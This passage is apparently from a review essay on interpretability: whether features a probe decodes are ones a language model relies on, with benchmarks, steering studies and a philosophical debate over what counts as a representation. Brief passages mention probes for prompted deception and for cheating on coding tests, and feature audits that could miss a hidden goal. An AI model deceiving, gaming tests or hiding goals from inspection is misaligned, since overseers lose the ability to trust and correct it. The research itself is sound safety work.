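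These heads are good evidence that the curve meets Ramsey's stricter demand, because it functions more like a map than like a row of firing pins. The same rotation works for many line widths because the order and spacing of the points on the curve match those of the counts. A network that merely looked up a response for each count would not need the distances between points.

The remaining step compares the space left with the length of the next word. The model represents these two numbers in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time. The errors may come from the model's uncertainty about the next word or from parts of the mechanism that the boundary leaves out.

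Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a new kind of mistake. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of changes to computer code they also attend to the string "@@", which can mark a new starting point for the count. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary text about aluminum drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and those that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more. No one would have expected this kind of mistake from a successful probe for character count.

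### Features that are not single directions

A search that treats every feature as one direction would have broken the character count into pieces. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as breeds of dog might be. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible and needs several dimensions.

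Features that span several directions can be found by grouping dictionary directions that point in similar ways and examining the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. The groups found this way included circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Interventions on such circles provide evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for calculations like adding days to a weekday. Testing directions one at a time could therefore understate reliance, because each direction in a circle may have only a small effect even when the whole circle has a large one.

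Even a one-dimensional feature may have two relevant directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish the direction that stores a feature from the direction used to read it in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (1, −0.75) reads "cat" without interference from "happy", because its dot product with the "happy" direction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But adding the probe's weights to the activation vector would also lower the reading for "happy". Changing only "cat" requires adding (1, 0).

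Garg and colleagues also prove that if *k* features can be active at once, the number of dimensions needed to read them grows roughly with *k*² for linear readers, but only in proportion to *k* for nonlinear ones. Any limit on format therefore also limits how many features the test can find.

### How well the methods find what matters

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how far to trust these tools. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, first test whether methods can find a circuit, meaning the connections that matter for a task. They keep the circuit, replace everything else with activations from another input, and measure

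faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit),

where each term is the model's preference for the right answer. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. The main score is the average distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method overall was an improved form of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. It scored 0.03 on the two-name task with GPT-2, and between 0.00 and 0.22 elsewhere. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that newer entries, including combinations of methods, reduced the GPT-2 score to 0.02.

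These are good scores for reproducing behavior, but finding the right connections is harder. In one test model with a known circuit, the same method ranked a true connection above a false one 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best method reached 81%, while patching each connection exactly reached only 28%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have scored lower because it was run on fewer examples, and that testing connections separately can't predict the effect of removing several together. The gradient's approximation error is therefore only part of the problem.

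Another set of tests checks whether a method can find where a model holds a particular variable. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy, in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The first two columns are for Gemma-2 2B and the last is for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Part of the vector exchanged | Position of the right answer | Continent of a city | Carried digit in addition |
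|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Selected raw entries | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS does best, as expected, because it is trained to produce the effect that the test measures. Sparse autoencoder features do no better than the raw entries of the vector. None of the methods produced good evidence that the models carry digits as people do, possibly because the models don't do so. Arad and colleagues report large gains on these tests from nonlinear methods, but those gains are evidence of reliance only if there is a limit on format.

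Researchers compare sparse autoencoders mainly on SAEBench, a collection of tests that Chanin (2026) audited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* A widely used dictionary for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.80 when a probe could use five of its features to recognize a property, and repeated runs varied by only 0.002. Another test removes features and measures the damage to one probe relative to others. When the test removed 50 features, the dictionary scored 0.094, and repeated runs varied by 0.021.

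With 500 features removed, that test gave lower scores the longer the autoencoder had trained. So did a related test of removing spurious correlations, and Chanin advises against using either. Both tests measure damage to probes, so even reliable versions would not show that the language model uses the features. The benchmark's RAVEL test instead measures changes in the model's own answers. Its score for causing the intended change was 0.676, but differences of less than about 0.075 between single runs may be noise.

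Reconstruction scores can also look good when the dictionary is mostly wrong. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same gap between reconstruction and feature recovery in a larger simulation. One autoencoder design there improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features without learning the features.

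Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real activations while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These did about as well as normal ones at editing the language model's answers (0.73 versus 0.72) and at having features that another model could describe (0.87 versus 0.90). The evidence is a little weaker than these scores suggest, since one restricted version let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves room to learn. Still, the results show that passing these tests doesn't establish that an autoencoder's dictionary lists the language model's own features.

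In the line-break study, dictionaries suggested variables that the researchers had not thought of, but the evidence of reliance came from later experiments on the whole curve. A laboratory that screens a dictionary should likewise treat it as a list of suggestions that may omit most of what the network uses.

### What each result licenses

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models into three levels. An *association* claim is that activations predict something, such as whether a model will refuse a request. An *intervention* claim is that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses under the tested conditions. A *counterfactual* claim is about what would have happened on one particular prompt if an activation had been different. Evidence at one level does not support claims at a higher level.

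Many papers leave this unclear. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Language models did most of the classifying, and in a repeat with seven models, the share ranged from 34% to 66%, so the exact figure is unreliable. Even the word "encodes" has no settled level, since the paper's rules for classifying claims put it at the top and its checklist for researchers puts it at the bottom. It is therefore safer to report what a study measured than to argue over which verb applies.

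The claim that a network relies on a feature is about the effects of interventions, while the claim that the feature caused one particular mistake is about what would have happened if the feature had been different. Counterfactual claims like the second are easier to examine in networks than in medicine, because researchers can rerun a network on exactly the same prompt, but nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Researchers still have to decide what to hold fixed and which alternative value to give the feature.

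Two further distinctions affect how a laboratory should report its results. Barez and colleagues call a component *necessary* if removing it makes a behavior disappear, and *sufficient* if it produces the behavior when it alone is active. If a network has two interchangeable copies of a feature, neither may be necessary by itself. Joshi and colleagues add that a successful patch doesn't show that a mechanism is unique, since another part of the network might produce the same effect.

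### A graded procedure

A laboratory could combine these methods in six steps and stop at any step, as long as it claims no more than that step supports.

| Step | Measurement | Control | Range of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decode | Accuracy of a probe or dictionary feature on new inputs | Random labels, an untrained network, and texts in which related properties vary independently | Texts like those in the test; no verdict on use |
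| 2. Screen | Gradient estimates for all candidates | Reliability scores, real interventions on the top candidates and on a random sample of the others | The chosen prompts and output measure |
| 3. Remove | Change in output after removing one candidate, then pairs or groups | Random directions, restored labels, and fixed and newly trained probes | That layer and those inputs; a null result covers only what the eraser removed |
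| 4. Change | Share of predicted outputs after exchanging natural values | Whole-state patching, a random network, new words and topics | The values exchanged and the kinds of input tested |
| 5. Trace | Effects on the components that write and read the feature | Interventions in the original network, size of the error terms, changes in attention | The prompts traced, until the same path appears on others |
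| 6. Predict | Success or failure on new kinds of input, including predicted mistakes | Equally large changes to the input that should have no effect | The kinds of text on which the predictions hold |

When features form a circle or curve, the whole shape should count as one candidate in steps 3 to 5. The controls in step 4 matter most for directions learned with DAS.

In the example with 688,128 features, the screen takes 1,600 forward and 1,600 backward passes. Removing the 1,000 highest-ranked features separately on all 1,600 prompts takes 1.6 million runs, and doing the same for a random sample of 1,000 others takes another 1.6 million. Testing every pair among the top 100 adds 7.9 million. The total is about 11 million runs, or 1% of the original 1.1 billion.

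Leaving some features unchecked limits what the laboratory can conclude. If none of the 1,000 randomly chosen features has an important effect, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the unchecked features do, but that could still be about 2,000 features. The procedure can show that a model relies on particular features on certain inputs, but it can't show that the laboratory has found every such feature.

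Gurnee and colleagues' study goes through most of these steps but tests a different range of text at each one. They removed the character-count subspace on ordinary prose wrapped at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the result supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku relies on that subspace to predict line breaks in such text. They swapped one count for another on only a single prompt, so the evidence that particular values lead to particular decisions is narrower. The study did not test documents in which the line width varies, so a laboratory would have to leave that case open.

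## Experiments that measured decoding and reliance together

Few studies apply all six steps of that procedure to one feature. Since 2025, however, several have measured both how well a probe decodes a property and the effect of changing the activations the probe reads. Some found a wide gap between the two, and others found almost none. A model may use a property even when the measured effect is small, because the effect also depends on which direction, position and output the researchers chose.

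### The parts of a truth direction

*Decodability is Not Causality* examines a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The prompts told the model to respond deceptively when labeling factual statements "True" or "False". The probe used the last vector of the prompt at layer 20 and had an AUROC of 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5. This means it ranked a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time.

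The researchers described the activations with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features. They ranked the features for the probe by |*w*·*d*|, the size of the dot product between the probe's weights and the feature's direction, and for the model by the average size of the gradient of the difference between the scores for "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

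Removing 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features high only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. The difference was smaller when each set had 16 features. Removing the shared features then flipped 12% to 13% of the answers, compared with the same 6% and 1% for the other sets. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the contrast narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.

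The probe's direction does affect the model's answers, since removing all of it flipped 18% of them. The experiment tested which parts of the direction produce that effect, and the two rankings are only rough guides to those parts. Removing the 16 features with the steepest gradients flipped only 5% of answers, about as few as removing the 16 best aligned with the probe. Neither ranking accounts for how active a feature is, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. The researchers therefore also chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's output, which depends on activation as well as alignment. Removing those flipped 17.6%, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. Inactivity can't be the full explanation, because the 16 best-aligned features made up more of the vector's length than the shared ones did (14% against 6%). Still, the 12% overlap mostly measures how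 far two imperfect rankings disagree, not the share of the probe that the model uses.

The study covers one model, one layer and one unusual task. In a sample of 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 before any removal, so its answers matched the truth only loosely. An attempt to extend the method to a probe for cheating on coding tests in Qwen3-8B failed, because the sparse autoencoder preserved only 26% of that probe's signal.

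### The direction a probe happens to find

As the earlier example of two entries with shared noise showed, the most accurate probe may not point along the direction a model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, demonstrate this with birth years in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and fitted linear probes to the vector at the end of the name. If one describes the activations by uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each direction is

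weight = covariance with birth year / (variance + λ/*n*),

where *n* is the number of prompts and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets λ to 0, while ridge regression uses a positive λ.

Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with birth year, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the direction that barely varies gets most of the probe's weight. With a ridge penalty of λ/*n* = 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1.

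To test each probe, Emneby and colleagues replaced the activation's component along the probe's direction with the component from a person born in another decade. They then compared the decade the model predicted with that other person's birth decade. The mean squared error was 13.7 without intervention and stayed at 13.7 with the least-squares direction. It fell to 7.1 with the best ridge direction and to 6.4 with a direction that DAS had learned from interventions. The angle to the DAS direction was 26° for the ridge direction and 85°, almost perpendicular, for the least-squares direction.

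Testing the probes on new people would have cast doubt on the least-squares probe, which did worse there than the ridge probe. The same check failed in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where the least-squares probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe even on held-out sequences, but steering along it did almost nothing. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty λ by its intervention effect, which someone who only probes can't do. Even their best directions left about half of the error in Llama.

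Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions in three models from different developers:

*w* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ.

Δμ is the difference between the mean vectors of the two classes, such as true and false answers, and Σ describes how vectors vary within a class. A small λ reduces the weight on directions in which members of the same class differ a lot, which helps a probe separate the classes, while a large λ gives the mean difference. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and the mean difference had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89.

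When Sadeghi and Becker steered the models, they set the strength of each push so that all directions disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction then had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect on the model's preference for true answers. For the sentiment of reviews, it had 99% to 111%, so it was also a good steering direction. The best steering direction still differed from the best probing direction, and it lay nearer the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Successful steering doesn't establish that a model ordinarily relies on a property, but these results show that a weak effect along the best probe's direction is poor evidence that the model doesn't use it.

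### Readable in one place and used in another

Activations can also affect the output when a probe can decode little from them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both this mismatch and its reverse in a vision transformer, which is not a language model. The model divides an image into patches, each with its own activation vector, and has one extra vector, called CLS, that gathers information for the answer. Huang and Chang trained it to count black shapes, which it did perfectly for up to ten.

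One experiment used an image of two shapes, A and B, and a copy of the image without B. Patching the vector at A from the first image into the run on the second changed the answer from 1 to 2 in the middle layers, even though A looks identical in both images. Linear probes on shape vectors at those layers recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered it with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the vectors no longer affected the answer. Probes on the CLS vector reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing that vector affected the answer only in the final layers.

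Some of these results follow from the design. Once attention has stopped moving information from the shapes to the CLS vector, any information still at the shapes goes unused. In the middle layers, attention may still be writing to the CLS vector, so later layers could correct a false count there. The effect of the weakly decodable vectors is more surprising, but the probes tested only whether the exact total could be decoded. When the first image had four shapes and the second had one, replacing shape vectors raised the answer to 2 or 3, never 4. The vectors may therefore encode something less precise than a count. Huang and Chang checked the pattern on 20 pairs of these simple images.

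*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, because the same test gave opposite results in different language models. The models completed rhyming couplets from first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". Ma and Rui used probes to predict the second line's rhyme word from the vector at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word of the new line, by as much as 38 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B.

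Ma and Rui then replaced the vector at the line break with the one from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines then rhymed with the new word. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, although replacing the vector at the first line's last word worked well. These two models evidently attend back to that word when they produce the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves to the line break at around layer 30, and five attention heads that carry it there accounted for about 90% of the effect.

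The patching used only five pairs of prompts, so the 95% interval around the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. Steering with ten different rhymes divided the models in the same way. Ma and Rui didn't test whether Qwen and Llama would use the rhyme information at the line break if the first line's last word were unavailable, so that information could be either useless or a backup.

### Task progress in a robot

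Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, set out three grades between reading a property and using it:

- *Weak decodability:* a linear probe predicts the property on new data of the same kind.
- *Strong decodability:* the same probe still gives the right value when someone changes the inputs on which the property depends.
- *Steerability:* if one moves the vector so that the probe reads a new value, the model acts as it would if that value were correct.

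They applied these to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A probe at layer 0 predicted task progress, measured as the share of time left in a successful run, very well (*R*² = 0.95). But when the instruction changed from a pear to an apple while the robot kept handling the pear, the probe's output hardly changed, so it had probably relied on the images alone.

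Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a probe at layer 10 on examples that included swapped instructions, which they labeled as no progress. This probe responded to the swap, but its *R*² on ordinary runs was only 0.33. Because every swapped instruction had the same label, the probe may detect a mismatch between the instruction and the scene more than progress on the new task.

For steering they used

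*z′* = *z* + (Δ/‖*w*‖²)*w*,

which raises the probe's reading by exactly Δ, because *w*·*w* = ‖*w*‖². They changed progress by 0.2 at layer 0. Probes at later layers registered no change, and the robot's movements stayed far from those that belonged to the later stage of the task.

Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this null result is narrow, since they tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength, in a simulator. They also used the layer-0 direction, which had already failed the test of strong decodability, and didn't try steering with the layer-10 probe. A separate experiment gives some evidence that the robot doesn't use the information that probe decodes. When the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten trials.

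Steering properties like progress may also fail because a feature can indicate that a computation is going well without making it go well, in which case strengthening the feature would not help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run their vectors through the same layers repeatedly. Probes could predict whether an answer would be correct, but steering along directions chosen in seven different ways did not produce more correct answers. The tests were small, and one had only 12 tasks.

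### Clause structure without behavior

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, intervened on 13 language models but measured the effect on other activations instead of on the output. They tested the idea, from Noam Chomsky's minimalist program, that the grammar builds sentences in units called phases. Their probe is a linear map trained so that the squared distance between two words' mapped vectors matches the number of steps between the words in a standard parse tree.

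The inner subject and verb are one step apart in the parse trees of "What did she think he ate?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and the baseline, "What did she see him eat?" A probe that captured only the parse tree would give equal distances in all three. At most layers of every model, however, the distance was shorter than the baseline in the sentence with "think" and longer in the one with "expect". Chen and Chin explain this by phases, since only the clause after "think" forms a complete phase that contains both words.

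They then replaced the main verb's vector in an early layer, putting the vector for "think" into a sentence with "expect" or the reverse, and left the words unchanged. The phase account predicts that "think" should push the inner subject away from "what" and pull it toward its verb, and that "expect" should do the opposite. All four shifts occurred in 8 of the 13 models. Swapping verbs of the same class had no consistent effect.

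The intervention therefore changes what probes read further on, in a pattern that a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce. But nobody checked whether it changes what the models write, and Chen and Chin leave that question open, so these features have neither passed nor failed the representation-reliance test. Chen and Chin also cite a 2025 comparison of 32 models in which the accuracy of such syntactic probes did not predict how well the models handled pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

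### Cases where reading and steering agree

Othello-GPT is the classic case of agreement, and newer ones come from ordinary language models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how models choose among tools, such as programs that look up the weather or send email. For each tool, they averaged the vectors for a few example requests, then matched each new request to the closest average. In Gemma 3 4B, this identified the right tool for 29 of 30 new requests.

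Adding the difference between two tools' averages switched that model's call to the intended tool in 56% of the pairs tested. Across eight models the rate was between 56% and 78%, while the unsteered models chose the intended tool in at most 1% of cases. Random vectors of the same length switched the call in no more than 3 of 210 pairs.

These numbers make the agreement look stronger than it is. A separate text encoder that saw only the request identified the tool about as well as the probe did, so the probe may only detect what the request is about. Most of the steering also took place at the last layer, where it can work by raising the score of the tool name's first token. But in the middle layers of three models, the steering direction switched more calls than a direction designed only to promote the name, so at least part of the effect arises before the last layer. Steering could not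 separate near-synonyms such as "send_email" and "send_message".

Results on question answering depend on which output one measures. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes decoded a model's yes-or-no answer before the model wrote its chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes the answer. In every case, steering along the probe's direction flipped the answer more often than steering at right angles to it. Steering at right angles also had a noticeable effect, and a model trained for reasoning seldom changed its answer under either kind of steering.

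*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced activations during the chain of thought. This changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. How strongly the model appears to rely on those activations therefore depends on which output is measured. The paper treats this result as exploratory and warns against concluding that the final answer is insensitive to those activations.

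### How large and how general the gap is

The decoding scores and effects below are in different units, so each row is best read by itself.

| Model | Property | Decoding score | Intervention effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Truth of a statement | AUROC 0.98 | Removing the direction flips 18% of answers | Partial agreement |
| Llama-2-7B | Birth year, least-squares probe | Error 0.38 on new people | None | Gap |
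| Llama-2-7B | Birth year, ridge probe | Error 0.28 on new people | Error in decade falls from 13.7 to 7.1 | Agreement |
| Three language models | Truthfulness | AUROC 0.96–0.98 | 21–64% of the mean difference's effect | Partial gap |
| Three language models | Sentiment | AUROC 0.96–0.98 | 99–111% of the mean difference's effect | Agreement |
| Vision transformer | Count, at shapes in middle layers | Low | Answer changes | Gap: effect without good decoding |
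| Vision transformer | Count, at shapes in final layers | Over 90% | None | Gap |
| Gemma-3-27B | Rhyme, at the line break | Up to 38 points above the next position | Up to 63% of rhymes change | Agreement |
| Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Rhyme, at the line break | Clearly above the next position | Almost none | Gap |
| π0.5 | Task progress | *R*² 0.95 | No shift toward later movements | Gap, on a narrow test |
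| 13 language models | Clause structure | Expected pattern in all 13 | Later probe readings shift as predicted in 8 | Output not tested |
| Gemma 3 4B | Tool the request needs | 29 of 30 | 56% of calls switch | Agreement |

*Language Unalignability* (2026) proposes scoring the gap as the probe's accuracy above chance minus the intervention effect, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. This score is hard to interpret. The truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct would get 0.96 for decoding, because its AUROC of 0.98 is 96% of the way from chance to perfect. With the flip rate of 0.18 as the effect, the gap would be 0.78, even though the model's answers do depend on that direction. A low flip rate can mean that the model barely uses a feature, or that most of its answers were too confident for one change to reverse.

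The gap between decoding and reliance can be total at a particular direction or position, as with the least-squares probe for birth year, or nearly absent, as with sentiment. Nobody knows how often it occurs, because nobody has tested a representative sample of properties. Researchers tend to choose cases likely to give a clear result, and several of these studies were designed to demonstrate a gap. Even similar models can differ. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text, each with an informative probe. Changing one direction had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B and no reliable effect in BAGEL.

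The broadest evidence is indirect because it uses correlational measures other than probe accuracy. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares these measures for many concepts with a measure of the concepts' causal effects, in five language models and on three sets of questions. The average rank correlations were between 0.00 and 0.22, which suggests that a strong association does little to predict which concepts have the largest effects.

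Most of the gaps in the table show only that a probe found the property in a direction or place that later computation doesn't use. Llama-2-7B still uses birth year, along a direction close to the ridge probe's. Qwen3-32B uses the rhyme, which it takes from the end of the first line, and the vision transformer needs the count for its answer. Task progress is the best candidate for a property that a model carries but never uses, though its test is the least thorough.

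## Whether reliance should decide what counts as a representation

Suppose further tests confirmed that the robot model π0.5 never uses its information about task progress. Researchers could then agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model represents its progress. No experiment would settle this, because they disagree about which states the word "representation" should cover. But they could compare definitions by what each helps them explain and predict, and what each leads them to overlook.

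### The case for reliance

If decodability is enough for representation, nearly every state represents many things. Baker and colleagues note that on the most permissive conception, any non-constant function of the input represents the input, and green leaves represent past sunlight. By Pimentel and colleagues' argument, even a network with random weights can carry all the information about a sentence's syntax. Such a network would therefore represent syntax, so learning that a trained model does too would reveal nothing about its training.

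Requiring reliance narrows the set of decodable features that count as representations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a finding that researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorize the object. The predictive parts are the natural place to look for what guides people's judgments.

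Knowing that a model relies on a feature also helps us predict what editing that feature will do, as Harding's example of the doctor and the patient showed. Goldstein and Levinstein give a similar example, in which a model reads "I ate these". Changing a plurality feature at "these" to singular should make "apple" more likely, but only if the model relies on that feature.

Reliance also matters when correcting errors. Baker and colleagues describe a robot hand that closes on empty air as though an object were there. To repair the robot, an engineer needs to find the internal state that made the hand close as it would around a real object. Another state might carry equally false information, but correcting it wouldn't help if it had no effect on the hand.

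Yetman adds that representations explain why behavior is robust, meaning that it survives small changes in circumstances. A squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points moves its muscles differently each time. An account of those movements explains one route at a time, whereas an account on which the squirrel represents the feeder's location covers them all. Yetman therefore proposes that a state represents a property if it meets four conditions:

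- *Information:* the state carries information about the property.
- *Exploitability:* the system can adjust its behavior to the state in a way that fits this information.
- *Behavior:* doing so enables robust behavior related to the property.
- *Role:* the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behavior.

Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. We can therefore use them to show that a feature is a representation, but not to rule out a feature the model doesn't use. Yetman nevertheless concludes from the failure of the role condition that a street map does not represent the ink at the printing factory. This follows only if the condition is necessary.

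Williams and colleagues define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and so to drive appropriate behavior. This definition would support Ramsey's demand. They acknowledge that machine learning researchers also use the word for any intermediate activation, but presume it caught on because people assumed activations perform this function.

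These arguments support only the milder version of the representation-reliance test. That version requires a feature's effects to fit the property, and Ramsey's firing pin would still pass it.

### Features that are idle only for now

In the two-number network, the topic entry *q* has no effect on the choice between "is" and "are". Suppose the developers later add a second output, which computes 0*p* + 3*q* and gives the text the heading "Method" if the result is positive and "Score" if it is negative. The vector for "knives" in a recipe is still (1, 1). Changing *q* to −1, which previously affected nothing, now changes the second result from 3 to −3 and the heading from "Method" to "Score". By the representation-reliance test, *q* has become a representation, although nothing about *q* itself has changed.

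Baker and colleagues regard this as a limitation of defining representations by their use. Developers who fine-tune a model need it to contain the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original model used it. Baker and colleagues also imagine someone who has memorized a foreign phrase by its sound. At first the memory doesn't help the person understand or answer anyone, but it becomes useful as they learn the language. Someone who counts only the states that affect current behavior would overlook the memory's role in that learning.

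A defender of reliance can reply that the verdict on *q* ought to change, because reliance is a relation between a feature and the rest of the network, which has changed. The memorized phrase represents its sound from the start, since the person can use the memory to repeat it, but it would be odd to say that it also represented the phrase's meaning to someone who didn't understand it. Baker and colleagues themselves describe states that acquire new roles, such as a region of visual cortex that may have evolved to represent faces and objects but comes to carry information about text in people who can read. On this view, learning can turn decodable information into a representation. Researchers can keep track of potential uses just by recording what is decodable as well as what the system uses.

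A change of task raises a harder problem because it requires no training. A language model might use topic to answer "What kind of text is this?" but not to choose a verb. Harding makes every verdict relative to a task, so the same activations can represent topic for one task and not for another. Yetman objects that such verdicts explain too little. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman therefore ties representation to behavior related to the property in general.

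This makes the verdicts more general, but they still depend on context, as Yetman's discussion of robustness shows. BERT, when trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, relied partly on whether the second sentence used only words from the first. That shortcut works on common test sets but fails on pairs such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". Whether BERT's behavior is robust therefore depends on which sentences one tests. Yetman accepts this and compares it to explaining why someone is good at making friends, where testing the person on jellyfish would be irrelevant.

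One task is therefore enough to show that a model relies on topic for something, but to show that it doesn't rely on topic at all, a researcher would have to rule out such reliance in every task the model can do.

The result of a test for reliance also depends on which outputs the experimenter measures. Baker and colleagues point out that neurons in the prefrontal cortex may hold something in working memory that the person never needs. The memory system has still used those neurons. A language model may similarly carry the name of a minor character through a story and use it only if a later sentence mentions that character. An experimenter who ablates the representation of the name and looks only at the next word will find no effect, so the experiment has to include continuations that depend on the name.

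### Knowledge that no single feature encodes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticize a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program stated this policy. A researcher who tested its internal states one by one would find none that represented the policy, although anyone explaining the program's games would need to mention it.

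The corresponding question for language models concerns what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network computes entirely with directions in activation space, each standing for one property that people can understand. If so, a large enough dictionary of features would describe the model completely.

In a 2024 essay, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind used Dennett's idea of tacit representation to argue against this hypothesis. Explaining how a chess player finds a legal move by supposing that the player has an inner board leaves much the same problem, because something then has to find a legal move on that board. The explanation must eventually reach machinery that behaves as the rules require without containing any statement of them. Similarly, saying that a model recognizes Arabic with an "Arabic feature" mostly postpones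 the explanation. The feature might respond only to Arabic letters, or it might also respond to grammar, which would be much harder to explain.

The essay also considers AlphaZero, a program that chooses chess moves partly by searching through possible continuations. Some state of the program must record the choice of one move over another, but the reasons for it may be spread over a search hundreds of moves deep. Some safety researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. This check could miss a goal that the model pursues without having a feature for it, just as bacteria behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that aim.

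The same researcher later reviewed the essay and judged that its argument was correct and should have been bolder, with a title that simply called the hypothesis wrong. The researcher considered the regress argument probably fatal to any version of the hypothesis on which each feature has a single understandable meaning. The weaker claim that networks compute mainly with directions, whatever those directions mean, was more defensible in the researcher's view but still doubtful. The researcher also concluded that sparse autoencoders are useful for exploring a model but do not reveal its true variables. Korznikov and colleagues' experiments with partly random autoencoders support that conclusion.

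The best reply on behalf of reliance is in Cummins's *Inexplicit Information* (1986), which takes up Dennett's story. Cummins distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. A chess program might contain and execute an instruction to bring the queen out early without any state that represents the instruction. The program represents the positions of the pieces, however, because it builds a record of them and reasons from that record. So Cummins denies that the program thinks it should bring its queen out early.

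Cummins still holds that the program contains information about the queen and that this information helps explain its play. Such information can exist in at least three ways without being stated explicitly.

Information can be implicit in the order of a program's steps. A program that finds faults in circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Once it reaches the capacitors, being at that step carries the information that the power supply works, even if nothing in its memory records this. A chess program might consider its less valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move. If it rates moves by their aggressiveness, few early moves will score well, so it will turn to the queen too soon.

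Information can also depend on the surroundings. Directions made up of left turns, right turns and a parked car can lead a visitor to Cummins's house without stating where it is. In the chess case, good opponents might respond to the program's opening in a way that leaves only the queen able to protect its knights.

Finally, information can lie in the instructions that a system executes. A language model's weights are roughly comparable to these instructions, and its activations to the record of the pieces. The comparison is only rough because a user can also put instructions in the prompt, which the model then carries in its activations.

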